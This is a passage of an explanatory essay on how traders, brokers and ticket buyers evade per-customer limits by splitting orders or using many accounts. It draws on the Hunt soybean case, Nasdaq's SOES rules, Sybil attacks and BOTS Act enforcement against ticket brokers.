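The CFTC had also asked for the family's profits from the illegal soybean position. The appeals court held that a judge could order this, but sent the question back because nobody had explained how to calculate the profits or who should receive them. Markey thought the calculation was impossible, and argued that there were no illegal profits because the Hunts had not moved the price. That last argument seems wrong, because a trader who holds three times the permitted amount earns three times as much from the same price rise, whatever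 caused it.

In 1981 the Hunts settled for $500,000. This was the largest penalty in the CFTC's history, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Hunts of Texas agree to $500,000 soybean fine*, but the family kept its profits. A price rise of 6.5 cents a bushel on the 7.8 million bushels of May soybeans they held above the limit would have earned them enough to pay it. Traders who had bet on a lower price sued the Hunts for their losses, but Decker dismissed the suit, holding that only the regulator could enforce the limit under the commodities laws. In terms of the cost condition, the chance of being caught was high but the loss was small compared with the potential gain.

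### The present aggregation rule

The CFTC published a policy on adding up positions across accounts in June 1979, four months after the Seventh Circuit's decision. It revised its rule in *Aggregation of Positions* (2016). To apply the rule, a trader starts with the positions in their own name and then answers four questions.

1. Does the trader control trading in any other account, directly or indirectly? If so, all the positions in that account count. Nelson Bunker Hunt's first orders for his children are an example.
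2. Does the trader own 10% or more of any other account or company? If so, all of its positions count, not just a share in proportion to the trader's stake.
3. Is the trader acting with anyone else under an agreement or understanding, whether or not they have stated it? If so, the other person's positions count too.
4. Does the trader have money in several accounts or funds with substantially identical trading strategies? These count together even if the trader owns less than 10% of each. Otherwise someone could buy 9% of each of twenty funds that all make the same bet.

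In a hypothetical case, the limit is 1,000 contracts. Maria holds 500 in her own account, a grain company she owns 30% of holds 400, and her sister holds 300. All are long positions in the same commodity and delivery month. Each account is under the limit, but together they hold 1,200 contracts.

If the sisters trade independently, Maria must count her own 500 contracts and the company's 400, for a total of 900, which is within the limit. If she places her sister's orders, or the two have agreed to buy together, she must also count her sister's 300, and the total of 1,200 is over the limit. If the company's traders work independently and Maria qualifies for an exemption for its positions, the company's 400 contracts no longer count, and the sisters may hold their 800 even if they are acting together. But if the company follows substantially the same trading strategy as Maria, she must count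 its contracts despite the exemption, and the total returns to 1,200.

Asking only who owned each account would have done little to stop the Hunts. The children's accounts were in their own names, neither brother owned the other's account, and William Herbert had given up his interest in Hunt Holdings days before it began to buy. Ownership is easy to check but also easy to rearrange within a family. Regulators can address those arrangements by also asking about control and agreement, but this requires much more evidence.

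### Passive owners and independent managers

Ownership can also link accounts that trade independently. Suppose a pension fund owns 15% of each of three companies and has no say in their trading. If each company holds 400 contracts, the fund must count all 1,200 as its own and exceeds a limit of 1,000 without having traded. Investors and energy and farm businesses complained to the CFTC about cases like this. Some wanted to raise the ownership threshold to 25% or 50%, and others wanted to count positions together only where one party controlled the trading.

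They argued, with good practical reason, that companies that trade separately would have to tell one another what they hold and coordinate their purchases to stay within a joint limit, so the rule would create the common action it was supposed to detect. Markey had noticed the same problem in 1979, when the majority wanted to hold the Hunts to a joint total of three million bushels. The family could hardly comply without the kind of combined statements of their holdings that the courts had just used as evidence against them.

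The CFTC kept the 10% threshold but allowed an owner to exclude a company's positions, even if it owns the whole company, provided neither knows about the other's trading and both enforce written procedures to prevent them from finding out. The owner files a notice, which takes effect immediately. The CFTC can ask for more information later and withdraw the exemption if the owner doesn't meet the conditions. The Hunts would presumably not have qualified because of their combined statements.

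Under a separate exemption, a fund that hires managers to trade its customers' money does not have to count their positions together if the managers make their decisions independently. The CFTC introduced the exemption in 1988 for commodity pools, which combine investors' money to trade futures, and extended it to other kinds of firms in 1991 and 1999.

In 2013 the CFTC proposed that anyone who owned more than 50% of a company should have to apply for the owners' exemption and wait for approval. Businesses called this unworkable, and the CFTC dropped the requirement in 2015. Senator Carl Levin had warned that even for smaller stakes, the agency could not check all the notices in time, and he wanted it to review the facts before any exemption took effect. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected that an owner could create several subsidiaries,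 each with its own limit.

The critics were probably right that the exemption depends heavily on honest notices, since a regulator cannot easily tell whether two managers have spoken to each other. The CFTC answered that owners still had to count the positions together unless they met the conditions. Without an ownership test, it would have had to investigate who controlled whom across the whole market. Under the rule, an owner of 10% or more has to show that the trading is separate, so the regulator can start from ownership, which is relatively easy to establish. Nasdaq's rules for small orders also relied on a presumption, but based it on whether trades took place within five minutes of each other.

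### Why the regulator could count by controller

The Hunt family had reported all its trades on time, and according to Markey those reports led to the CFTC's lawsuit. Each account was in the name of a real relative or company and traded through a broker, so investigators could find out who had placed an order and where the money had come from.

Large traders also hold most of the contracts, so the regulator can learn a lot from relatively few reports. On April 16, 2024, traders large enough to have to report their positions held 93% of the long side of 867,734 soybean contracts, according to CFTC data republished by Tradingster (2024). Far fewer people can afford to hold millions of bushels than handle nearly $10,000 in cash at a bank.

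Enforcement can be slow even when the regulator has reports and no hidden accounts to connect. The CFTC (2021) fined the meat company Tyson $1.5 million for exceeding its limit on soybean meal futures and for failures in reporting and record-keeping. Tyson had been over the limit on more than 590 dates in five years, by an average of 38%.

A trader can try to avoid the reports by keeping every account below the reporting threshold, but a large position then requires many accounts. The Hunts' 23.7 million bushels came to 4,740 contracts. If reporting began above 100 contracts, they would have needed at least 48 accounts instead of eight, each with a plausible owner, a broker willing to accept it and enough money to cover its losses.

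## Small orders on Nasdaq, 1984 to 1999

On Nasdaq, an American stock market, the limit on small orders applied to each order separately. A trader could therefore get past it with a single account, whereas the Hunts had needed their relatives' accounts to get past theirs.

In the 1980s Nasdaq was a network of dealers, known as market makers. A dealer quoted two prices for each stock, a bid at which it would buy and a slightly higher ask at which it would sell. Dealers earned their money from the gap between the two, called the spread. To trade for a customer, a broker usually telephoned a dealer. In 1984 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body that regulated the market, introduced the Small Order Execution System (SOES) for small investors. A broker entered the customer's order, the computer immediately bought or sold the shares at the best price any dealer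 was quoting, and the dealer learned of the trade just afterward.

The system accepted orders of up to 200, 500 or 1,000 shares, depending on the stock, with the highest limit for actively traded ones. Anyone who wanted to trade more had to negotiate with a dealer.

### Why dealers could not refuse

Dealers could at first choose whether to take part in SOES. When the stock market crashed in October 1987, many of them left the system, and brokers had to telephone dealers who were already hard to reach. According to the SEC's *Appendix* to its 1996 report on Nasdaq, every dealer in Nasdaq's larger stocks had to accept SOES orders from June 30, 1988, and a dealer that withdrew its quotes without a valid excuse could not return for 20 business days, up from two.

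A dealer had to fill orders at any one quote only until they totaled five times the maximum order size, or 5,000 shares in a stock with a 1,000-share limit. This was a shared-resource cap because it applied no matter who sent the orders.

Some traders soon found a way to profit from the new obligation. They watched the news and the dealers' quotes for any dealer that was slow to change its price, traded at the old price through SOES, and closed the position shortly afterwards at the new one, as Judge Ginsburg (1993) explained in *William Timpinaro, et al., Petitioners, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*. Dealers called these traders "SOES bandits".

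Suppose a dealer is offering a stock at $20.25 when good news comes out. Other dealers raise their bids to $20.50, but this one is a few seconds late in updating its price. A trader who buys 1,000 shares from the slow dealer and sells them at $20.50 earns $250 before commissions. Five such orders would buy everything the dealer had to sell at the old price and earn the trader $1,250. Splitting the purchase cost little more than a commission for each extra order.

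### One investment decision

The SOES rules prohibited dividing a large order into smaller ones to fit the limit, and NASD had already disciplined several firms and individuals for doing so. But the rule referred to dividing an order, and in the summer of 1988 NASD noticed traders who never placed a large order. Some controlled several accounts and, to buy a stock, entered an order of the maximum size for each account at the same moment. Others entered a series of orders in their own accounts.

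NASD's *Notice To Members 88-61* (August 1988) therefore treated several orders as one if they came from a "single investment decision" and were for accounts under one person's control. A person controlled an account if they owned it, could trade in it at their own discretion, or held a power of attorney to trade in it. Brokerage employees were also treated as controlling the accounts of close relatives, including parents, siblings, children and in-laws.

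A regulator can't see when someone makes a decision, so NASD added a presumption that trades within any five-minute period in accounts controlled by the same person came from a single decision.

For example, a broker called Dana has discretion over four clients' accounts and enters an order for 1,000 shares for each at 10:00. The orders count as one order for 4,000 shares and break the rule. If the four clients instead call separately and each asks for 1,000 shares, the decisions are theirs, and all four orders are allowed. If Dana decides at 10:00 to buy for everyone but enters the orders six minutes apart, they still break the rule, but the presumption no longer applies and NASD has to prove some other way that there was only one decision.

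Waiting six minutes was of little use to a bandit, because the slow dealer would normally have changed its price by then. The presumption therefore suited this kind of trading better than it might seem. But it could also catch a customer who bought 1,000 shares, read something new three minutes later and decided to buy another 1,000. The notice did not explain how that customer could prove the decisions were separate.

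Like the aggregation rule for futures, this rule applied a single limit to all accounts under the same control. Unrelated clients therefore shared one limit if the same broker had discretion over their trades. According to the SEC, this allowed NASD to treat much of the bandits' business as split orders, and trading by the brokers that specialised in that business fell. The Security Traders Association, which represented dealers, had asked NASD to combine such accounts less than a month before the notice appeared.

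### Limits on professional traders

The test did not affect a trader who bought 1,000 shares, sold them and then did the same with another stock. In December 1988 NASD barred "professional trading accounts" from SOES. NASD's *Notice To Members 88-103* (1988) defines such an account as one that made five or more day trades through SOES in a day or showed a professional pattern, such as a high proportion of day trades. A day trade meant buying and selling about the same amount of the same stock on the same day.

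This gave traders a new threshold to stay under. Some opened a position through SOES and closed it another way, so the trade did not count. In October 1991 NASD changed its definition of a day trade to include trades with only one side in SOES. It also began to count day trades in accounts under common control together, according to NASD's *Notice To Members 91-67* (1991). Someone who made four day trades in each of three accounts now had a total of twelve. The new rules also gave a dealer about 15 seconds after each trade to update its quote before it had to accept another order in the same stock.

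NASD also added broader criteria, including "excessive frequency" of short-term trading, without saying how much was excessive. A vague limit is harder to evade than a number because traders can't deliberately stay just below an unknown threshold, but it also leaves those who want to comply unsure how much trading is allowed. The SEC found that NASD's own analysts had no objective way to separate excessive from acceptable trading. Notes and testimony about a 1990 committee meeting indicated that members preferred a "you know it when you see it" standard.

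Traders and their brokers challenged the rule in court. In 1993 a federal appeals court left it in force but sent it back to the SEC, which had approved it. Ginsburg thought that five of the seven criteria for a professional pattern were open to almost any interpretation, and suggested that numerical thresholds might fix this. NASD withdrew the rule that December, acknowledging that its effects had been limited.

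### The cut to 500 shares

The next rules limited everyone's orders instead of trying to identify professionals. From January 1994, no one could enter an order for more than 500 shares, and a dealer had to accept only twice the maximum order size at one quote, down from five times, according to NASD's *Notice To Members 94-1* (1994). The rules also banned short sales (sales of borrowed shares) from the system. The SEC approved them for one year.

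In a stock that previously had the 1,000-share limit, these changes reduced the dealer's compulsory commitment from 5,000 shares to 1,000. In the example above, a slow dealer could now lose at most $250 before it had a chance to change its price, however many traders or accounts sent orders. This effectively protected dealers against splitting, but it also meant that an ordinary investor with 800 shares to sell could no longer sell them through SOES.

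NASD asked to extend the rules, arguing that they had narrowed spreads, but the SEC was not persuaded. In May 1994, NASD had presented data to dealers showing that spreads had not narrowed. The 500-share limit expired in March 1995 and the SEC restored the 1,000-share limit, but it extended the rule that had reduced dealers' exposure.

### The dealers' case and the traders' case

The dealers argued that SOES was for small investors, and that professionals were using it to place orders that dealers had no right to refuse. A dealer responsible for dozens of stocks can't react to every piece of news within seconds. If it loses money whenever it is slow, it will widen its spreads to recover the loss, and all investors will pay more to trade. It might also stop dealing in some stocks. Small investors' orders might also have to wait behind those of professionals.

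The traders replied that dealers could protect themselves by keeping their prices up to date. They also said they needed automatic execution because dealers often refused to honour their quotes over the telephone, although the rules required them to.

Ginsburg considered the dealers' theory sound but incomplete. Dealers who fear a loss from an old price will update their quotes more quickly, which benefits everyone who relies on those quotes. The SEC had not measured whether this benefit was smaller than the harm. The judge also asked why a trader barred from SOES would not telephone a dealer instead. If the rule protected dealers only because they were illegally refusing telephone orders, it would be arbitrary.

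The SEC's investigation later supported much of the traders' complaint. Dealers in most Nasdaq stocks had followed a convention of quoting only in even eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between the best bid and the best ask at 25 cents or more. NASD's committees had dismissed at least 29 apparently valid complaints about dealers who refused to honour their quotes, while NASD had set up a dedicated telephone line for complaints about SOES trades. Of the 49 people who served on its Trading Committee between 1987 and 1994, 39 came from firms that made markets, and none came from a firm generally thought to specialise in SOES trading. NASD accepted the SEC report's publication without admitting or denying its findings.

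So spreads were wide for reasons unrelated to the bandits. The bandits may still have widened them somewhat, since much of what they earned came from dealers, but the evidence does not show by how much. That evidence was a weak basis for rules that dealers themselves had largely proposed.

### What the traders earned

The traders stayed in business through years of rules against them. Harris and Schultz (1998), in *The trading profits of SOES bandits*, found that the traders made a small average profit per trade but traded dozens or hundreds of times a week. According to Barber, Lee and colleagues (2004), the data came from two brokers and covered roughly 20,000 trades over three weeks, and the traders lost money almost as often as they made it.

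The investment manager Gary Karz, summarizing the study, reports that the traders at both firms made money overall after commissions. Profits declined on positions held for longer than 80 seconds, and positions held for more than five minutes lost money. To profit, the traders also had to close their positions at a price inside the spread, which they did on two other electronic systems, SelectNet and Instinet. Those who both bought and sold through SOES usually lost money.

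The bandits therefore profited mainly by being fast, and a fast trader could make money without exceeding 1,000 shares. Rules against splitting limited how much one trader could take from a slow dealer, but trading faster than dealers remained profitable. Harris and Schultz thought the bandits outperformed dealers' employees, who had more information, because the bandits kept their own profits and bore their own losses. Their results cover only two firms for a few weeks, so they are weak evidence about day traders in general. Barber and colleagues found that more than eight in ten day traders in Taiwan lost money in a typical six-month period.

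### The end of the presumption

Nasdaq abolished the five-minute presumption in January 1999. NASD's *Notice to Members 99-21* (1999) gives two reasons. First, in a letter of June 1997, the SEC had questioned how anyone could rebut the presumption without guidelines for doing so. Second, dealers needed less protection because a new rule let them quote the amount they wanted to trade, instead of at least the maximum SOES order. A dealer that wanted to sell only 300 shares could now offer 300, which left less for a splitter to take.

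Splitting an order was still prohibited. The notice gives the example of dividing an order for 5,000 shares into five SOES orders of 1,000. Sending 4,000 shares to SelectNet and the other 1,000 to SOES would also break the rule. But NASD could no longer rely on the timing of several orders to prove that they came from one decision.

### Lawful order splitting

Outside SOES, dividing a large order is normal and usually lawful. A pension fund that wants 500,000 shares rarely buys them all at once, because an order that large would push up the price before the fund finished buying.

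Albert Kyle explained the reasoning in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In his model, one trader knows what a share is worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Dealers see only the total of everyone's orders in each round of trading. They raise the price in proportion to the buying, because heavy buying may mean that somebody knows the share is worth more. The informed trader therefore does better to buy gradually, hidden among the other orders.

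Suppose dealers raise the price by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares bought, and other people's orders have no net effect on it. A trader who buys 5,000 shares in one round pays 50 cents extra on each of them, or $2,500. If the trader buys 1,000 shares in each of five rounds, the extra cost per share is 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 50 cents, or $1,500 in total. A pension fund with no special information can save money in the same way, because dealers can't tell it apart from a trader who has some.

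Data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange show how common splitting is. In many markets, a buy order tends to follow other buy orders and a sell order other sell orders, and the pattern persists over very long sequences. In 2005 Lillo, Mike and Farmer proposed that this happens because traders split large orders. Their theory makes a precise prediction. If the probability that a trader places L orders in a row in the same direction is proportional to L^(−α−1), then the correlation between two orders τ trades apart should fall in proportion to τ^(−γ), where

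γ = α − 1

Testing this requires knowing who placed each order, which public data do not include. Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory*, used Tokyo data from 2012 to 2020 with account identifiers. They tested whether each trader's sequence of buys and sells in a stock could have come from tossing a coin, and classified the trader as a splitter if the test rejected this at the 1% significance level. They then measured α from the splitters' runs of orders and γ from the market as a whole.

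Typically, about a quarter of the traders in a stock were splitters, and they placed about 80% of the market orders, which are orders to trade immediately at the best available price. The measured values of α and γ agreed closely with the prediction. For Toyota's shares in 2020, α was about 1.62, which gives a γ of 0.62. At that value, when the distance between two orders grows tenfold, the correlation between them falls to about a quarter of its previous level.

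The researchers also had to work out which accounts belonged to the same trader. The exchange limits how many orders a trader can send from one "virtual server" in a given time, and some high-frequency traders hold several servers to avoid this limit. Sato and Kanazawa (2023) explain in the companion paper, *Quantitative statistical analysis of order-splitting behaviour of individual trading accounts*, that they assigned two servers to the same trader if an order came from one and its cancellation from the other. This method can't separate the clients of a broker that sends all their orders through the same servers, so some apparent traders may be several investors.

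The results are strong evidence for the theory, but the coin test only detects that a trader keeps buying or keeps selling. It can't distinguish one decision to buy 50,000 shares from fifty separate decisions to buy 1,000 each. NASD had the same problem with its "single investment decision" rule, even though it could question the people involved.

A pattern of split orders is therefore poor evidence of evasion on its own. A rule that flagged every trader who placed an unusually long run of orders in one direction would flag the traders responsible for most of Tokyo's market orders. From 1993 NASD used a narrower pattern to decide which firms to examine, listing those that frequently placed several SOES orders in the same stock within a short time, at or near the maximum size. Orders that cluster just below a limit are more suspicious than a long series of purchases, but an investor who wants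 only 1,000 shares also places an order at the maximum.

### Rules against splitting today

Current US rules allow splitting orders to get a better price but prohibit it for certain other purposes. Since 2006, *5290. Order Entry and Execution Practices*, a rule of NASD's successor, FINRA, has prohibited brokers from splitting orders mainly to increase the payments they receive. For example, a broker paid a fixed amount for each order it sends to a trading venue could divide one customer's order into ten and collect ten payments, with no benefit to the customer.

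In December 2025 several of Nasdaq's options exchanges added a broader prohibition on splitting orders to their rulebooks. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as shares, at a fixed price. Nasdaq PHLX's rule prohibits splitting an order "for any purpose other than seeking the best execution of the entire order" (Federal Register, 2025), and Nasdaq BX adopted the same rule (SEC, 2025). Both exchanges said they were writing down longstanding guidance. NYSE American, NYSE Arca and MIAX already had similar rules.

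The PHLX notice mentions evading maximum order sizes as one of the practices behind the rule. Another is splitting orders to get the special treatment given to small ones. On PHLX, a dealer known as the lead market maker gets preference in filling orders for five contracts or fewer. A broker that wants to favour this dealer could divide an order for 50 contracts into ten orders of five, so that the dealer gets preference on each one.

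An investor who divides the same 50 contracts into ten orders to avoid moving the price has done nothing wrong. As with cash deposits below $10,000, whether splitting is an offence depends on its purpose. Timing can help an exchange judge that purpose, because an investor who wants to hide the size of an order usually spreads the smaller orders over time. Ten five-contract orders that reach the same exchange at the same moment hide very little, and the broker would find them harder to explain.

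## False accounts on online services

Banks, commodity brokers and stock exchanges usually know who their customers are, so the difficulty in those cases was showing that several known people or orders belonged together. Many online services know far less about their users, because anyone with an email address can often open an account under any name, and the service deals only with the account.

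### How many identities one party can present

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, studied whether computers with no prior information about one another can tell how many separate parties they are dealing with. He was interested in peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a system may keep a file on five computers in case one fails or its operator cheats, but this gives no protection if the five are really one machine using five names.

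In Douceur's model, participants communicate over a network that delivers every message to everyone. An identity is anything that lets others recognise the same participant again, such as a cryptographic key. Honest participants present one identity each, and dishonest ones present as many as they can. The model favours the defenders because nobody can break the encryption or block the network. An attack that succeeds in the model should therefore also succeed on a real network.

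If no trusted authority certifies identities, a participant can test each newcomer directly or rely on the word of participants it has already accepted.

A direct test of whether two identities belong to different parties must require something that one party could not do twice at once. Douceur considers requiring a quick reply, the storage of a large amount of unique data, or the answer to a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it at least ρ times (rounded down) at once.

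Suppose the weakest honest computer needs a full minute to solve a puzzle, and an attacker's machine is 50 times as powerful. If every identity has to solve a separate puzzle in the same minute, the attacker can present 50 identities.

The tests must also be simultaneous, because an attacker can reuse its computing power as soon as one test ends. If newcomers can take the test at any time, the same machine can add 50 identities a minute, or 72,000 a day. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data and drop any identity that fails to produce them. However, the test then permanently occupies most of each participant's storage.

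Vouching saves participants from having to test everyone else themselves. But if a participant accepts any newcomer that 20 accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who already has 50 can use them to vouch for as many new ones as it likes. In general, when q vouchers are required, a group of n attackers can do this if n is at least q, or if their combined resources at least equal those of q + n of the weakest participants. A single attacker facing a requirement of 20 vouchers therefore needs only 21 times the power of the weakest participant's computer.

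Even an attacker with the weakest computer can succeed if the honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker divides the 1,000 participants into 50 groups of 20 and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Each identity gets the 20 vouchers it needs, so the attacker ends up with 50 accepted identities. By the previous argument, those 50 could then vouch for an unlimited number of others.

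Douceur concludes that a Sybil attack is always possible without a central authority, except under conditions he considers unrealistic for a large system. All participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity at the same moment. If they also accepted identities that others vouched for, they would have to require more vouching identities than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* categorised 90 papers on the problem and found no general solution.

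In such a system, a per-entity cap at best limits activity per unit of computing power. A party with 50 times the resources gets 50 times the allowance, and more if the tests are not simultaneous. But Douceur proved only that the attack is possible. Whether anyone would attempt it depends on the cost of the extra identities and the return from them.

### Services with an owner

A ticket website has an owner that decides which accounts to accept, so Douceur's result does not apply to it directly. The owner could act as the trusted authority and check every customer's passport, but most websites rely on things that other organisations issue, such as phone numbers, payment cards and internet addresses.

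Douceur called this implicit certification and warned that it is fragile. One file-storage system identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on whoever allocated those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the internet would have weakened the system's security without any change by its designers. Ticket sites have a similar problem, because a phone company or bank may know who its customers are but has no reason to limit each of them to one number or card.

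### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

Artists often price tickets below what some fans would pay, so anyone who buys them can resell them at a profit. They ask for a limit on how many each customer can buy so that the tickets reach more people. Splitting purchases across accounts changes who gets tickets at the original price, but not how many tickets there are, because the number of seats is fixed.

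Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in 2016. It forbids anyone to circumvent a security measure or other control that a ticket seller uses online to enforce its posted limits or purchasing rules. The act does not set any limit itself. It also forbids people to sell a ticket obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

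The FTC sued the ticket broker Key Investment Group under this act. According to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the group created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts between November 2020 and January 2024. From November 2022 to December 2023, it made over 107,000 purchases for nearly $57 million and resold some of the tickets for about $64 million.

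*Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (Sicurella, 2026) reported in July that the FTC had already settled a smaller case, against Elite Events, a broker that also traded as Smart Scalpers. The FTC alleged that Elite Events had bypassed limits for more than 2,400 events. The table compares one concert from this case with three from the complaint against Key Investment Group. The last column shows how many accounts would have been enough if each had bought up to the limit.

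| Concert | Ticket limit | Tickets bought | Accounts used | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, March 2023 | 6 | 273 | 49 | 46 |
| Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | 4 | 1,530 | 277 | 383 |
| Bad Bunny, May 2024 | 6 | 61 | 19 | 11 |
| Metallica, 2025 (Elite Events) | 6 | 277 | 75 | 47 |

For the Springsteen concert, the accounts bought an average of 5.5 tickets each, although the limit was four. Either Ticketmaster did not enforce the limit on every account, or it applied the limit to each purchase instead of each account's total. The complaint does not specify which. In the other three cases, the brokers used more accounts than the limits required, perhaps because an account can't always get its full allowance in a busy sale.

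### What an account costs and earns

Another identity is worth using if the value of using it up to the cap (v·c) exceeds its price plus the expected penalty (k + p·F). The complaint against Key Investment Group contains enough figures to estimate most of these terms.

The group gained $119,227 on its 273 tickets for the Taylor Swift concert, or about $437 each, before business costs. An account that bought the maximum of six tickets earned about $2,620. At the Springsteen concert the group gained about $14 a ticket, so an account that bought four earned about $55.

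The University of Cambridge's index, published in December 2025, put the average price of text-message verification in the United States at 26 cents across many platforms. That figure is not specific to Ticketmaster, and verification is only part of the cost of an account. Key Investment Group also bought accounts from strangers. Its flyers in Baltimore offered $5 for opening an account and between $5 and $20 each time the account received a code for an early sale.

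An account with one early-sale code would cost at most $25, about 1% of what it could earn from Taylor Swift tickets. Making those purchases unprofitable would take an expected penalty of almost $2,600 per account, compared with about $30 for the Springsteen concert. If verification were the only cost, its US price would have to rise about 200-fold to deter the Springsteen purchases and 10,000-fold to deter the Taylor Swift ones.

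The group could also reuse an account for several concerts. At $5 each, its 13,000 accounts would have cost about $65,000. It gained $5.7 million from reselling tickets to 3,261 non-sports events between June 2022 and December 2023. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but the accounts were clearly a minor expense.

The tickets were the main expense. Key Investment Group paid about $146 per ticket for those events and gained less than $18 on each, or 12%, before paying for staff and other expenses. Taylor Swift concerts accounted for less than 1% of the tickets but roughly a fifth of the gain. A modest increase in the cost of an account, or in the chance of a cancelled order, could therefore discourage splitting for many ordinary concerts. It would do very little to discourage splitting for the few concerts that fans most want to attend, where the limit matters most.

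Legal penalties have so far added less to p·F than they appear to. Elite Events and its owners agreed to a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the FTC suspended all but $300,000 because they could not afford the full amount. The remainder is about $125 for each of the 2,400 events. The broker bought tickets to one Metallica concert for $50 to $270 and resold them for $100 to $400. At a gain of only $50 a ticket, it would have earned nearly $14,000 from that concert.

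The settlement's other terms may matter more. The order permanently bars the two owners from using multiple accounts to get around limits, and lets them buy tickets online only with cards and payment accounts in their own names. This applies the limit to the people who control the accounts, much as the futures regulator does with traders, but the FTC could do this only after it had identified the owners.

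### Phone, card and device checks

Ticket sellers compare accounts to find those that may belong to the same buyer. Each check uses something most people have only one or a few of.

In a phone check, the seller sends a code to the customer's number and can limit how many accounts share a number. In a card check, the seller looks for the same payment card or billing address on several accounts. Device checks rely on the internet address or on cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it on the next visit.

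These checks are little trouble for most honest customers, but they burden some more than others. A family may share one computer, and everyone in a student residence may share one internet address. Someone without a mobile phone can't receive a code. A customer who changes phones or travels may look like someone new, and one who values privacy may object to a record that links their devices, cards and purchases.

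Suppose two flatmates each buy six tickets to the same concert for different groups of friends. Both have kept to the limit, but their orders share a joint credit card and an address. Until at least July 2025, Ticketmaster could cancel orders linked in this way under its policy if it decided that the buyer had broken the limit, and might refund them without the fees. Stricter enforcement would catch more brokers but also take tickets away from more people like these two, because a seller lenient enough to spare them would probably also miss any broker whose accounts share as little as theirs do.

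A seller could avoid some of these mistakes by asking for proof that each account belongs to a different person, but someone would have to issue that proof.

### Key Investment Group's defence

In July 2025, Key Investment Group (2025) sued to block the FTC's investigation, saying it had bought its tickets without bots (programs that buy tickets automatically). After the FTC filed its own suit, a company spokesperson told PYMNTS that the agency had turned a law against malicious software into a weapon against legitimate businesses.

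In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) points out that the act applies to "any person" and mentions bots only in its acronym. People working together can do the same harm as a program. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the act, and Senator Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, had told the court that they never meant to restrict it to bots. The judge also rejected the argument that the act was too vague to apply to people who don't use bots.

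The broker also argues that Ticketmaster knew about its accounts and had authorised them, Relix reports. Some evidence supports this. In February 2024, after learning of the FTC's investigation, the group used one of its invented names to tell Ticketmaster about the 61 Bad Bunny tickets and ask for a cancellation. A customer support employee replied that the limit applied to each account, and that purchases with different accounts and cards were within the guidelines. Ticketmaster's published policy, however, required each account to belong to a unique individual and prohibited using several accounts to exceed a limit.

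One reply from a support employee is weak evidence of what the company had decided. A presentation that Ticketmaster prepared in 2018 is stronger evidence that it knew, because one slide attributed 3,188 accounts and 33,088 concert tickets to Key Investment Group. The broker later acquired thousands more accounts. The p in the cost condition is therefore the chance that someone both notices the splitting and acts on it, since a splitter loses nothing by being noticed if no one acts.

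The judge held that the act applies no matter how strictly a seller enforces its rules, and left the question of Ticketmaster's consent for later in the case. That holding seems right as a reading of the text, and it protects the artists and fans the limits are meant to serve. But it is harder to say that a broker "circumvented" a control if the company operating it had agreed to let the broker through. The answer may depend on whether anyone with authority at Ticketmaster gave permission or merely failed to object.

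The group's other complaint is that the FTC counts tickets by company instead of by individual. This would matter more if, for example, ten employees had each bought six tickets in their own names for a company outing. It would be unclear whether they had broken a six-ticket limit, because Ticketmaster's policy lacks a detailed test of ownership, control and agreement like the futures regulator's. The allegations against Key Investment Group are easier to judge because they involve thousands of invented customers.

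In June 2026 the judge also dismissed the broker's own suit, reversing an earlier position. According to *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* (Koenig, 2026), the judge concluded that the broker could raise its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case instead.

### A seller that earns from resale

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed the limits it advertised. The suit also concerns fees that customers did not see until late in a purchase.

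Ticketmaster handles the original sale of tickets and also runs a resale marketplace. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025), it can collect fees from a broker who buys a ticket, from the same broker on resale, and from the fan who buys the resold ticket. Customers paid $3.7 billion in fees on resold tickets from 2019 through 2024.

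An example with invented fees shows the incentive. A ticket costs $100 plus a $15 fee. If a fan buys it and goes to the concert, the site earns $15. If a broker buys it and resells it on the site for $200, the site might charge the broker 10% and the new buyer 20%, earning another $60 for a total of $75. If the broker resells it elsewhere, the site earns only the original $15. So the site gains from brokers breaking its ticket limit only if they resell enough of the tickets on its marketplace.

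In the 2018 presentation, Ticketmaster compared the costs and benefits of keeping some brokers' concert tickets off its marketplace. Five such brokers had 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 concerts. Ticketmaster estimated that excluding those five brokers' tickets could cost it about $7.7 million in transactions and $959,000 in operating income. These sums are small for a company of its size, but it also warned on the slide of a "serious negative economic impact" from applying an eight-ticket limit across the board, which would have affected many more sellers.

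The FTC alleges that a senior executive wrote in an email copied to Live Nation's leaders that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers' violations. TicketNews' *FTC sues Ticketmaster, says company turned a blind eye to bots* (2025) also reports the allegation that Ticketmaster rejected tougher identity checks because they were "too effective". Ticketmaster also offered brokers TradeDesk, software that Inside Privacy's *FTC sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for deceptive pricing tactics* describes as a way to track their tickets. No court has yet tested these allegations, and short quotes from internal messages can look worse in a complaint than in context.

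The incentive exists even if the worst allegations prove wrong. The seller decides how hard it is to open an account and what happens to accounts that break the rules, so it largely controls k, p and F. On Nasdaq, the dealers who lost money to order splitting pressed for rules against it, but in ticketing most of the loss falls on fans who pay more and artists who wanted them to pay less, rather than on the seller.

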